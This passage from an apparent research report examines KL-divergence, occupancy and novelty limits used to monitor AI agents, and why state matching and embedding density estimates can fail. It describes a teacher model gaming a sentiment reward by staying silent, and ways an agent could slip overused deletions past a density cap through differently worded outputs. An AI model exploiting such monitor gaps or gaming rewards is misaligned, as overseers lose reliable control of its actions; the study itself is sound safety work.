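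If harm varies inside a group, a small abstract divergence does not rule out a large increase in harm. For example, if deleting a branch counts as editing, deletions could rise from 0.01% of steps to 1% while editing stays at 70%, and the abstract divergence would be zero. A large abstract divergence always reflects a real difference in behaviour, though the difference may be harmless.

Using whole transcripts avoids this problem, even for harms that the transcripts don't record. In the earlier example, the agent saw the same confirmation from two servers, but only one had a backup of the deleted branch. If both policies work on the same mix of repositories, the chance that a backup exists, given the transcript, is the same under both. Adding the backup to the state would therefore leave the KL divergence unchanged, so limiting the divergence between transcript distributions also limits the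 loss of unbacked work. A designer who merges transcripts to ignore differences in phrasing loses this protection and has to know which details can't matter for harm.

### Measuring the states a model visits

Nie, who also treats the full text so far as the state, writes the distribution of visits as an average over prompts and steps:

$$d^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\{s_t=s\}\right]$$

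Here T is the length of the answer, and the bracketed term is 1 when the model is in state s at step t and 0 otherwise. Nie measured how far training had moved this distribution by sampling answers to a fixed set of prompts, cutting them into prefixes and turning each prefix into a simple list of word features. Nie then compared the features before and after training using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy. Although the definition keeps every distinct prefix as a separate state, this measurement treats prefixes with similar words as close.

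The experiment trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B-Base, on school mathematics problems in several ways, then measured how much of its score it kept on two general tests. Harsh training on worked examples moved the distribution by 0.01093, and the model kept 82.6% of its general score. A second model, which learned from the first one's continuations of its own partial answers, moved by 0.01092 but kept 95.2%. Reinforcement learning moved the model by 0.01098, and it kept 99.0%. The largest shift, 0.01470, came from a run that kept 98.1%.

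So the size of the shift did not predict the damage. Because the study used one small model and crude word features, it can't show whether the problem was the features or the use of a single number to measure the shift. The KL divergence in Lemma A.7 doesn't depend on features, since it can be estimated from the two models' token probabilities alone, but it would also count every harmless change of wording.

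### When the base policy is an imitation

Even a perfect measurement gives only the distance from the base policy, which for a language model is usually an imitation of people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, ask whether an agent that stays close to the imitation also stays close to the people being imitated. They limit the KL divergence over the agent's whole lifetime, which equals the expected sum of the per-step divergences, as in Lemma A.7 without discounting.

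Their first result is that an agent close to a model of human behavior can be far from the humans, even when the humans are close to the model. Suppose careful engineers never run a certain destructive command, a model trained on their work gives it a probability of 0.01%, and an agent copies the model exactly. The engineers' divergence from the model is 0.0001 nats and the agent's is 0, but the agent's divergence from the engineers is infinite because it sometimes runs a command they never run.

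Theorem 1 of the paper concerns events that have never happened before. It assumes an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of human behaviour and halves an explanation's weight for each extra bit in its program. For every explanation, there is a slightly longer one that makes the same predictions until the new event, then predicts that people will pursue the agent's reward by whatever means work best. Both fit all data from before the event equally well, so more training data does not reduce the longer one's relative weight. If describing the switch takes 30 extra bits, an agent can pursue its reward this way after the event with a total KL divergence from the imitator of about 21 nats, however long it runs.

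As data accumulates, fewer simple events remain that haven't yet occurred, so the next new one takes more bits to describe. But the number of bits grows extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

An experiment tested whether anything similar happens in practice by having the language model Mixtral play both a teacher and a student. Training rewarded the teacher for making the student's replies sound positive, as scored by a sentiment model, with a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token conversation. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply scored a neutral 0.5. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few turns, and staying silent after that added very little. With 10 nats, the teacher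 stayed silent less reliably. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the original model's teaching to the 20-nat teacher's in 88.7% of comparisons.

A 20-nat budget would thus rule out the harmless change of phrasing, which has a divergence of 88 nats, but still allow a teacher who refuses to speak. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the teacher was silent at least as often, even though the divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should look at total divergence instead of divergence per token.

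The experiment supports only part of the theory. Mixtral is not an ideal imitator, and silence is a simple behaviour for reasons unrelated to the reward. With real networks, the KL penalty can also be too large. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) addresses base policies that become overconfident in states the demonstrations don't cover. If such a policy gives nearly all the probability to one action, the penalty is huge even for harmless alternatives. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) finds another weakness in a simplified setting, though it concerns performance rather than safety. A KL penalty weak enough to allow large improvements pulls the policy back strongly only after the probability of the best answers has fallen exponentially.

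Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any of its plausible explanations assigns. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the agent asks for help with the remaining probability. With high probability, a KL limit against this imitator is at least as strict as one against the trusted people. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently, and the agent may ask for help often at first.

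A LessWrong commenter objects that the plan in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* works only until someone wants an AI to do what people can't. People can reward a cure for malaria, for example, without recognising the intermediate steps as things they might do. The paper concedes that staying close to human behaviour could limit what a superhuman system achieves.

Another comment suggests applying the KL penalty at several scales, including to high-level summaries of the text. Nobody in the thread tested this. By the data-processing inequality, the divergence between summaries can't exceed the divergence between transcripts, so a limit on summaries adds protection only if it is tighter. Suppose the summary records whether the teacher stayed silent throughout, which happens in one in 22,000 of the original model's conversations. A limit of 20 nats on transcripts doesn't rule out silence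 in every conversation, but a limit of 1 nat on summaries would allow it in at most about 14% of them. The designer would have to know in advance that silence was worth recording.

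## Deciding when two text observations are the same state

Merging transcripts requires a rule for when two texts count as the same state. Website-testing programs have needed such a rule for years, because a crawler that maps a site by following its links has to decide whether each page is new or a near-duplicate, such as the same product page with a different advertisement. If the rule is too strict, the crawler keeps exploring copies of one page and may never finish, but if it is too loose, the crawler skips pages that work differently and leaves them untested.

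Researchers who train language agents also have to decide when two observations are the same state, for a reason unrelated to safety. One way to work out which steps in a long run deserve credit for its success is to compare steps that different runs took from the same state. Their papers therefore measure how often an agent's observations recur, which also matters for any limit on visits.

### Matching observations exactly

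Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, runs an agent several times on one task and scores each run against the group's average. Every step in a run gets the same score, so training discourages the good steps in a failed run along with the bad ones. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, add a comparison between single steps. Their method, GiGPO, runs the agent eight times from the same starting point and files each step in a hash table, under the text of the observation that the agent had just received. Two steps end up in the same group only if their observations match exactly. The method then scores each action by the return that followed it:

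$$A(a_t)=R_t-\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{j\in G}R_j,\qquad R_t=\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,r_k$$

Here G is the group, r is the reward at each step and the discount factor γ is 0.95. A second version also divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

The paper illustrates this with an online shop. In one run, the agent opens the wrong product, goes back to the search results, opens the right product and buys it. In another, it clicks through to the next page of results and never finds the product. The agent makes all three choices from the same results page, so GiGPO can rank the right product first, the wrong product second and the next page last.

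Feng and colleagues tested the method in ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text, and WebShop, a simulated shop with over 1.1 million products. With a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the better version of GiGPO had a success rate of 86.7% in ALFWorld, compared with 72.8% for GRPO, and 67.4% in WebShop, compared with 56.8%.

In ALFWorld, groups with only one step made up less than 35% of all groups throughout training, from which Feng and colleagues conclude that over 65% of states recur. For WebShop they give the example above but no count. Some of the recurrence comes from an agent revisiting a state within the same run. Early in training, about 22% of the ALFWorld groups had ten or more steps, and since there were only eight runs, each of those groups must include such repeats. The share later fell to about 15%, and by the end most groups had six to eight steps, probably because all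 eight runs followed much the same route.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, also match observations exactly, but they join them into a graph and average each state's value over all the runs that pass through it. Their method, G2PO, beat GRPO by 22.2 percentage points in ALFWorld and 14.4 in WebShop with the same small model. The gain was only 2.8 points in AppWorld, where an agent calls software through Python and reads the returned data and error messages. Exact matches may be rarer among such outputs, but the gain could also be smaller because AppWorld is harder or because the model was larger.

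### Singleton groups

A step whose observation matches no other forms a singleton group. Its return is then the group's average, its score is zero, and the comparison teaches the agent nothing. Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization*, give the distribution of group sizes under exact matching in ALFWorld:

| Training iteration | Size 1 | Size 2 | Size 3 | Larger |
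|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 36.2% | 15.6% | 11.2% | 37.0% |
| 80 | 34.2% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 39.3% |
| 120 | 30.2% | 16.2% | 13.6% | 40.0% |

They attribute the singletons to how detailed each observation is. Two runs can reach the same place at different times, or after different events, and receive slightly different texts.

The paper describes these figures as shares of steps, but they are probably shares of groups. If 36.2% of steps were singletons, at least 63% of groups would be singletons, because every other group contains several steps. Feng and colleagues found that less than 35% of groups were singletons. *BIPACE* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reran GiGPO and found 34.2% early in training.

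Over the first 130 iterations of that second experiment, 27.3% of groups were singletons, but the average group had 7.5 steps, so singletons accounted for only about 3.6% of steps (27.3% / 7.5).

### Estimating how much is still unseen

A novelty limit depends on how often the next observation will match nothing in the reference data. Good-Turing estimation, which I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed during their wartime codebreaking, answers this from the data alone:

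$$P(\text{next observation is new})\approx\frac{n_1}{N}$$

Here N is the number of observations and n₁ is the number that occur exactly once. To see why the formula works, we can pick one of the N observations at random and treat it as the next one. It is new to the remaining data only if its text occurs nowhere else, which is true of n₁ of the N observations.

Suppose the base policy's runs contain 10,000 observations, of which 6,200 occur once. The estimated chance that the next observation is new is then 0.62. A novelty limit based on exact matches would stop the agent at about six steps in ten, even if it behaved exactly like the base policy. If all 10,000 observations are different, as complete transcripts usually are, the estimate is 1. With 10,000 independent observations, the standard error is at most about one percentage point.

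For ALFWorld, the estimate is about 0.04 if singletons make up 3.6% of steps, but over 0.3 if Fang and colleagues' figures are shares of steps. Even the lower figure applies only to further steps on the same task, since GiGPO compares runs that share a task and a starting point. It is also probably too low, because steps within a run are not independent. An error message that appears five times in one run doesn't count as a singleton, even if no other run has produced it. A better test is to set aside a whole run and count how many of its observations appear in none of the others. To predict what happens on new tasks, a designer should set aside whole tasks.

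A low estimate does not show that the matching rule is good, because merging observations can only reduce the number of singletons. Putting every observation into one group makes the estimate zero.

### Comparing the wording

Fang and colleagues' own method, ProxMO, replaces groups with degrees of similarity. It turns each observation into a list of word weights using TF-IDF, which gives a word more weight if it appears often in that text and rarely in others. The similarity of two observations is the cosine of the angle between their lists. It is 1 for identical wording and 0 for texts with no words in common. ProxMO then compares each step's return with a weighted average of returns from the same task, using the weights

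$$w_{ij}=\frac{\exp(\text{sim}_{ij}/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(\text{sim}_{ik}/\tau)},\qquad \tau=0.1$$

Suppose a step has a similarity of 1 with itself and 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 with three other steps. The weights are then 72.7%, 26.8%, 0.5% and 0.01%, so the average depends almost entirely on the step itself and its closest match.

The paper says this eliminates the singleton problem, but the formula as written only makes the problem gradual, because the average includes the step's own return. The score equals 1 − wᵢᵢ times the difference between that return and the weighted average of the others. With seven other runs, the score keeps 49% of that difference if all seven have a similarity of 0.8, 4.5% if they have 0.5, and 0.03% if they have 0. The agent therefore still learns almost nothing from an observation unlike all the others.

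With the small model, ProxMO succeeded in 90.6% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 85.2% for GiGPO in the same study. Part of the gain comes from a separate adjustment for task difficulty, but removing the similarity weights hurt performance more than removing that adjustment.

*STAPO* (Qi, Liang et al., 2026) matches structured observations exactly and free text by similarity, but still assigns each step to a single group. Under similarity matching, unlike exact matching, observation B can be close to both A and C even though A and C are far apart. If each observation joins the nearest existing group, B may end up with A or with C, depending on which came first. This adds a little noise in training, but in a safety limit A might be an allowed state and C a forbidden one, so whether B is allowed could depend on the order of the observations.

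Another option is to decide by hand which details count. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Hista and Numca*, do this for models that solve maths problems. Numca describes a half-written solution by the numbers in it, and estimates its chance of success from all the attempts that reached the same numbers. When checked against 20 fresh continuations of each half-written solution, Numca's estimates had an average error of 0.136, against 0.164 for a plain average over all attempts at the problem. Numca had no advantage on science questions, where numbers rarely mark progress (its error was 0.217, against 0.215 for the plain average). Even in maths, the rule would treat "x = 3 is a solution" and "x = 3 is not a solution" as the same state.

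### States with the same future

Similar wording is only a substitute for what matters, which is what can happen next. Bisimulation makes this idea precise. A way of sorting states into classes is a bisimulation if any two states s and s′ in the same class satisfy, for every action a and every class C,

$$r(s,a)=r(s',a)\quad\text{and}\quad\sum_{s^+\in C}P(s^+\mid s,a)=\sum_{s^+\in C}P(s^+\mid s',a)$$

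Two states are bisimilar if each action earns the same reward in both and leads to each class of bisimilar states with the same probability. The same conditions then hold for the next states, and for the rest of the run. For example, two copies of a repository in folders with different names are bisimilar if nothing the agent does depends on the folder's name.

Bisimulation depends on the reward, which seriously limits its use for safety. Suppose the coding agent is about to delete the branch in two states, one where the server has a backup and one where it doesn't. If the reward depends only on whether the test passes, the backup never affects the reward. The two states are then bisimilar, even though the deletion destroys a colleague's work when there is no backup. A designer could also require each action to be equally harmful in both states, but would first have to define how to measure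 harm.

Nobody can write down the transition probabilities of a real terminal, so BiPACE approximates bisimulation with the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes while reading. The method takes the hidden state at the end of the prompt, from a layer some way before the last, and scales it to length 1. It then goes through the steps in order, adding each to the nearest group if its cosine distance (one minus cosine similarity) from the group's centre is at most 0.10, and starting a new group otherwise. The hope is that a model's hidden states will be similar when it is about to behave the same way.

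Wang and colleagues prove that grouping states shifts a step's score by at most 2Lε on average if any two states in a group are within 2ε of each other and expected returns change by at most L per unit of distance. But the distance in the theorem is based on rewards and transitions, and the researchers assume that the cosine distance between hidden states corresponds to it.

The table compares their groups with those from exact matching, using a 7-billion-parameter model. TextCraft is a text game about crafting objects from recipes. The last column divides the share of singleton groups by the average group size, so its values are approximate.

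| Environment | Matching | Singleton groups | Average group size | Steps in singletons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Exact | 27.3% | 7.5 | 3.6% |
| ALFWorld | Hidden states | 18.0% | 11.7 | 1.5% |
| TextCraft | Exact | 50.3% | 7.1 | 7.1% |
| TextCraft | Hidden states | 22.4% | 21.6 | 1.0% |

With this model, BiPACE reached 97.1% success in ALFWorld, compared with the 90.8% that Feng and colleagues reported for GiGPO. Hidden-state grouping alone reached only 93.0%. Most of the gain came from a second change, which compares the average return of each action with the average for its group. When the researchers kept that change but grouped observations by short sequences of characters instead of hidden states, success was 95.4%. Grouping by wording therefore worked nearly as well, since the difference of 1.7 points is small given standard deviations of about one point over three training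 runs.

These results show that larger groups can help training, but they don't show that the grouped states have the same future. A group can also be too large. With a smaller model, a threshold of 0.10 put all the calibration observations into one group, so the researchers used 0.05 for that model in ALFWorld. They also warn that the method stops distinguishing states when all observations look alike, as in a puzzle game with nearly identical grids.

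Hidden states would pose a further problem for an occupancy limit because they change as the model learns. This is acceptable in BiPACE because it only compares steps from the same round of training. An occupancy limit compares two policies, so it needs the same definition of a state for both.

### One text for two states, two texts for one

Even exact matching can merge different states. Feng and colleagues print an ALFWorld run in which the agent must heat an egg and put it on a countertop. The agent arrives at countertop 1 empty-handed at step 4 and again with the heated egg at step 10, and both observations list the same objects in the same words. At step 4 it moves on to countertop 2, where it finds the eggs. At step 10 it puts the egg down and succeeds. Success earns a reward of 10, so the discounted returns are 7.35 at step 4 and 10 at step 10. If these two steps were grouped, their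 average return would be 8.68, and the correct move at step 4 would score −1.32 relative to that average.

In their WebShop run, the product page also has identical text before and after the agent selects a colour and a size, but clicking "Buy Now" places a different order before the selection than after it.

For a coding agent, over-matching can hide what the agent is able to do. Suppose it checks a repository in two sessions, and both times the terminal prints "nothing to commit". In the first session, the agent's credentials only allow it to read from the server, but in the second they also allow it to delete branches. The same deletion command would fail in the first session and destroy work in the second. If a new policy has deletion rights a hundred times as often as the base policy but sees this text equally often, the density ratio of the merged state is still 1, just as it was when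 deletions counted as editing.

Under-matching is the opposite error. An agent can delete a branch with a git command, which prints a line of confirmation, or through the hosting service's API, which might return only a status code. The effect is the same, but exact matching records two states. A novelty limit may then raise a false alarm over a familiar action, while a density cap can miss an overused one. If no state may take up more than 1% of steps, deletions with ten differently worded outputs, at 0.5% each, add up to 5% without breaking the cap. Training under the cap would favour such variants, because each one avoids the penalty.

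Better similarity scores don't remove either error. *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scores similarity with a cross-encoder, a model that processes two texts together. Its method, SCPO, compares the steps of failed runs with those of a successful run and gives extra reward for new matches. The small model's success rate in ALFWorld was 93.7% with SCPO, compared with 86.7% with GiGPO.

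Xu and colleagues concede that the scorer can match steps that are worded alike but have different effects, and miss equivalent steps that are worded differently. They add that a matched step may be irrelevant or even harmful in its context. Preliminary experiments on maths and code showed no clear improvement, which they attribute to the scorer's inability to tell a correct step from a subtly wrong one. That is a bad sign for coding agents, since `rm -r build/` and `rm -r build /` differ by one space, but the first deletes a folder and the second also targets the entire file system.

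### Why training tolerates these errors

Methods such as GiGPO can work despite grouping errors because they use the group's average only as a baseline b, which they subtract from the return. Subtracting any baseline that depends only on the state leaves the average policy update unchanged:

$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)\,b(s)=b(s)\,\nabla\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)=b(s)\,\nabla 1=0$$

In the egg example, the correct move gets a negative score, but any other action at that step would be measured against the same inflated baseline. A badly chosen group therefore makes the updates noisier without changing their average direction. This holds only approximately for GiGPO, because a step's own return is part of the average and a run can appear in a group more than once. It does not hold for SCPO's extra rewards, though SCPO limits the damage by crediting each step of the successful run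 at most once.

Feng and colleagues also point out that if no observations match, GiGPO turns back into GRPO. A novelty limit has no such harmless fallback. If nothing matches the reference data, it stops the agent at every step. A designer who loosens the limit until the agent can work may make it so loose that it never stops anything.

A safety limit also has to be right about individual states, while training only needs to be right on average. If a matching rule is wrong at 0.1% of steps, it makes about ten mistakes in 10,000 steps. Ten wrong baselines hardly affect training, but in real work one of those mistakes could come when the agent is about to delete the only copy of a branch. The training papers evaluate their groupings mainly by task success, which would not reveal such a mistake because the task's test passes whether or not the branch survives.

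### Why benchmarks overstate recurrence

ALFWorld builds its observations from templates, such as "You arrive at countertop 1" followed by a list of objects, and includes no clock times or random identifiers. The agent chooses from a list of permitted actions, and all eight runs start in the same room with the same task. WebShop also builds its pages from templates, and each run has at most 15 steps. These features make exact repeats far more likely than in ordinary work, where a coding agent gets a different repository from each user and other people may change the files while it runs.

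Small variations quickly make matches rare. Suppose two runs produce the same test report except for three timings, each with 20 equally likely values. The chance that all three agree is 1 in 8,000.

A designer can clean up observations before matching them, as Wang and colleagues suggest for G2PO. A simple program could remove timings and the names of temporary folders. But some details that look random are not safe to remove. A commit identifier determines which version of the code the agent is about to deploy, and the agent may need a process number to shut down the right process.

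## Estimating state density from embeddings

Cleaning up observations before matching them removes only the differences that a designer has thought of. Embeddings tolerate small differences more generally. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, often several hundred, and is trained to place texts with similar meanings close together. Without needing exact repeats, a monitor can embed every observation from the base policy's runs as reference data, embed each new observation as it arrives, and estimate how much of the reference data lies nearby.

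In the formulas below, x is the embedding of a new observation, N is the number of reference embeddings and d is the number of dimensions. Most systems scale embeddings to length 1, so the squared distance between two of them equals 2(1 − c), where c is their cosine similarity.

### Nearest-neighbour density

This estimator takes in x, finds the distance rₖ to the k-th closest reference embedding, and returns a density:

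$$\hat p(x)=\frac{k}{N\,V_d\,r_k^{\,d}}$$

V_d is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. The ball around x that just reaches the k-th neighbour contains k/N of the reference data, and dividing that fraction by the ball's volume gives the density. In two dimensions, an observation whose k-th neighbour is twice as far away has a quarter of the density.

Kang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *DRILL*, use a variant of this estimator for simulated robots. They train a model to predict video, and weight its errors by how often the robot's policy reaches each situation. Each camera observation becomes an embedding with 256 dimensions, and an index holds a million recent ones. For a new observation, the estimator finds the 16 nearest and returns a value proportional to

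$$1+\sum_{i=1}^{16}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2}{2h^2}\right),\qquad h=0.1$$

The search added less than 2% to the time of a forward pass, so speed is no obstacle. But each neighbour adds at most 1 to the sum, so the value lies between 1 and 17. A state with 16 exact copies in the index gets the same value as one with 100,000. The estimate may be good enough for weighting errors in training, but an occupancy limit has to distinguish a density ratio of 5 from one of 500, which this estimator can't do because it can't return a ratio above 17.

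### SimHash counts

SimHash goes back to counting. It multiplies the embedding by a random matrix A with b rows and keeps only the signs of the results:

$$\phi(x)=\text{sign}(Ax)\in\{-1,+1\}^b$$

The b signs identify one of 2ᵇ cells, and the estimator returns n, the number of earlier embeddings in the same cell. *CDE* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested a training bonus proportional to 1/√n.

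Each row of A defines a random plane through the origin, and the sign records which side of the plane x is on. Two embeddings separated by an angle θ are on the same side of one plane with probability 1 − θ/π, so with b planes they share a cell with probability (1 − θ/π)ᵇ. With 16 planes, that probability is 48% for a cosine similarity of 0.99, 8.4% for 0.9 and 1 in 65,536 for 0. The cells are a random state abstraction that usually separates very different texts but also splits more than half of the pairs with a cosine similarity of 0.99.

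### The elliptical score

The elliptical score measures how poorly past embeddings cover the direction of a new one. It takes in x and a d × d matrix Σ that summarises the reference data, and returns a single number:

$$s(x)=x^\top\Sigma^{-1}x,\qquad \Sigma=\lambda I+\sum_{j=1}^{N}x_jx_j^\top$$

The small constant λ keeps Σ invertible. If all N reference embeddings are the same vector of length 1, the score of that vector is 1/(λ+N), and the score of any perpendicular vector is 1/λ. The score therefore works like one divided by a count, except that similar embeddings share their counts. The average score over the reference embeddings can't exceed d/N. For 10,000 observations in 512 dimensions, that limit is 0.051, so a score of 1 would be very unusual.

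Because the score depends on directions, it can miss new combinations of familiar things. Suppose the reference data contain one vector 99 times and a perpendicular vector 99 times, with λ = 1. Both score 0.01, and so does the vector halfway between them, even though it never occurred in the data. If embeddings combine in roughly this way, an agent that has often deleted temporary files and often read the production database could look familiar when it deletes the production database.

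### Conflicting evidence from generated answers

Dai and colleagues tried using SimHash counts to reward unusual lines of reasoning while training language models on maths problems. They embedded each prompt and answer using the model's own last-layer hidden states and counted visits to each cell. Most answers fell into the same cell or neighbouring ones, so the counts carried little information. They blame the embeddings, which they think can't distinguish between different ways of reasoning. The evidence is a histogram from a preliminary experiment.

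Tuyls, Foster and colleagues had more success with the elliptical score in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025). They averaged the model's last-layer hidden states over all the tokens of an answer and reduced the result to 512 dimensions with a random projection. In the main experiment, the model wrote many answers to each question. The algorithm picked one at random, then repeatedly added the answer with the highest score relative to those already picked. They counted how many answers they had to check before finding a correct one. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 model, this method made checking over 50% more efficient than random picking on two sets of maths problems, a number puzzle and a set of programming tasks.

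They also added the score to the reward during training. On AIME 2024 competition problems, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way solved as many problems in 80 attempts as the same model trained with plain GRPO solved in 256.

The two results are compatible if the hidden states of all answers have a large component in common. Suppose every pair of answers has a cosine similarity of 0.95. Sixteen planes create 65,536 cells, but about 18% of pairs would still share one. The elliptical score, by contrast, depends on how the answers differ. The common component stops affecting it after a few answers because the reference data already cover that component. This is a hypothesis, since the two papers used different models and tasks, but the hidden states of one model in BiPACE were similarly close together.

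However, weak models, such as the half-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5, gained nothing from the score or did worse with it. The score also didn't help with answers sampled at a high temperature, which makes the model's choices more random. Tuyls and colleagues suspect that incoherent answers look novel without being correct. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, added the same kind of bonus when training a model to write stories. The trained model's win rate against the original fell from 73.9% to 60.0% on one benchmark and from 69.3% to 48.9% on another, while its score on a third rose from 80.9 to 82.2.

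These experiments scored model-generated answers rather than environment states, and they rewarded novelty instead of restricting it, so none of them tested a safety limit. Exploration methods can tolerate errors that a safety limit can't, because a wrong score leads only to a wasted check or a missed idea. Tuyls and colleagues also compared each answer only with others to the same question, and during training they drew a new random projection at every step. Their scores therefore lack the fixed representation that an occupancy limit needs.

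Dai and colleagues eventually abandoned counts. One of their replacements trains several value estimators on different parts of the data and uses the disagreement between them as a sign of unfamiliarity. They prove that in a simplified setting, where rewards and transitions are linear in known features, this disagreement converges to a multiple of the square root of the elliptical score. In practice, disagreement was lower on training questions than on two other sets of questions. The method doesn't need a separate embedding, but it measures uncertainty about the reward, so like bisimulation it can miss any harm that the reward doesn't measure.

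### The problem of dimension

The nearest-neighbour formula raises the distance to the k-th neighbour to the power d. With 256 dimensions, a 1% increase in that distance divides the estimated density by 1.01²⁵⁶, or about 13. For a neighbour with a cosine similarity of 0.900, a 1% increase in distance corresponds to a fall in similarity to 0.898. A density ratio of 5, like the one for deploying in the earlier example, corresponds to a difference in distance of only 0.63%.

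Harmless edits can move an embedding much further than that. *CreativeBench* (2026) found that adding a short comment to a program, which leaves its behaviour unchanged, moved its embedding by a cosine distance of 0.0075. A shift of that size at right angles to the direction of a neighbour with similarity 0.900 would increase the distance to that neighbour by 3.7% and reduce the estimated density about 10,000-fold in 256 dimensions.

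A common reply is that text embeddings have a low intrinsic dimension: each embedding has hundreds of numbers, but the texts an agent meets may lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions. We can measure the surface's dimension, m, by counting neighbours at two distances. If doubling the distance multiplies the number of neighbours by about 1,000, then m is about 10, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. An estimator that uses this m in place of d is far more stable, since a 1% error in distance changes the density by only about 10%. Plaut and colleagues' bound on the average shortfall would also fall faster, roughly halving over a million steps in ten dimensions, compared with a 7% fall in a hundred dimensions.

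Even if embeddings lie near a surface with few dimensions, the number of dimensions probably varies from place to place. Reports from one test suite may differ in only a few ways, while web pages differ in many. Densities per unit of 5-dimensional and 20-dimensional volume can't be compared, so the monitor couldn't use them to determine whether a particular test report is rarer than a particular web page. The surface may also mostly capture topic and style, in which case the difference between a safe command and a destructive one could be smaller than the random scatter around the surface.

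### The problem of coordinates

Another problem is that density depends on the choice of coordinates, because it is probability per unit of volume. This remains true in low dimensions, even with unlimited data and a perfect estimate. Suppose 40% of an agent's tool results have between 10 and 100 lines and 60% have between 100 and 1,000. Per line, the shorter results are on average almost seven times as dense (0.40/90 against 0.60/900). If we instead measure length by its base-10 logarithm, each range has a width of 1, so the longer results are denser (0.60 against 0.40) and the shorter ones count as rarer.

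For an invertible change of coordinates f, the general rule is

$$p_{f(X)}\big(f(x)\big)=\frac{p_X(x)}{\left|\det \partial f/\partial x\right|}$$

The denominator is the factor by which f stretches the volume around x. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows that, for any continuous score s that stays above some positive number, an invertible change of coordinates can make the density of every point x equal s(x). The construction stretches a single coordinate by the factor p(x)/s(x) at each point and leaves the others alone. The new density is then p(x) divided by p(x)/s(x), which is s(x). So any ranking of states from common to rare is correct in some coordinates.

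Requiring the embeddings to follow a standard distribution, such as a bell curve, doesn't help. In two or more dimensions, Le Lan and Dinh can swap the densities of a normal point and an outlier without changing the overall distribution. The problem also remains when a representation has few dimensions and contains only relevant information.

This problem can arise even when nobody has chosen an embedding to hide dangerous states. Le Lan and Dinh give an example with ordinary colour values, using an image that is almost entirely black, with about one white pixel in a thousand. A person would see the white pixels as the anomalies, but they have the same density as the black ones because the shades of black are spread over a thousand times as much colour space. A density test flags only a particular dark grey that nobody would notice.

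An embedding model makes such choices implicitly. If its training places texts on different topics far apart but barely separates texts that differ by the word "not", unusual topics will look rare but unusual negations won't. A designer could let the embedding define which differences matter, but would then have to show that those differences are relevant to the harms in question. Le Lan and Dinh similarly conclude that density methods need explicit prior knowledge. They add that their construction doesn't apply directly to discrete data, such as text, where probabilities don't depend on coordinates. For text, the arbitrary choice is which texts to group together.

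### What density ratios can save

A density ratio doesn't depend on the coordinates, because stretching the space around x divides both policies' densities by the same factor, which cancels. In the example above, if 20% of a new policy's tool results are the shorter kind and 80% are the longer kind, the ratios to the base policy are 0.5 and 1.33, whether we measure length in lines or in the logarithm of lines.

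Estimating a ratio of densities can also avoid raising a distance to the power d. The monitor embeds equally many observations from both policies, draws one ball around x, and counts how many come from each. If 40 of the 50 nearest observations come from the new policy and 10 from the base policy, the estimated ratio is 4. The ball's volume cancels, so no distance has to be exact. The discriminator in ORPO estimates the ratio without measuring distances.

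This is an important advantage of occupancy limits over novelty limits, which usually have only the reference data. To use a ratio in a novelty limit, a designer would need a second distribution to represent abnormal states, and would have to guess in advance what those states look like.

As with merged states, the ratio can hide a harmful change if the ball contains both deletions of the agent's own branches and deletions of colleagues'. A smaller ball would help only if the embeddings placed the two kinds of deletion in different regions.

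### Small edits that reverse the meaning

Embeddings often don't separate a sentence from its negation. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its negation. The negation was closer in eight of nine models and tied with the paraphrase in the ninth, and its similarity to the original was never below 0.93. Cao then ran the comparison on a standard set of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. The negation was closer than the paired sentence in about 23% of pairs rated nearly equivalent and 52% of pairs rated roughly similar.

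Long texts make this worse. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), adding "very well" to a 40-word sentence about grants produced a similarity of 0.96. Negating one of the two sentences raised it to 0.98.

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, explains that instructions are especially prone to this problem because people usually reverse them by changing a word or two, but restate them faithfully in mostly new words. In Frias's texts, reversals shared about 72% of their words with the original, while faithful restatements shared only 6%. A score that follows wording will therefore rate the reversal as closer to the original. Frias also tested a check from a working agent system, meant to flag rewritten instructions whose meaning had changed. It missed all 56 changes, including one from "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug", which had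 a similarity of 0.9608. It did worst on changes from "must" to "should" and on changed quantities.

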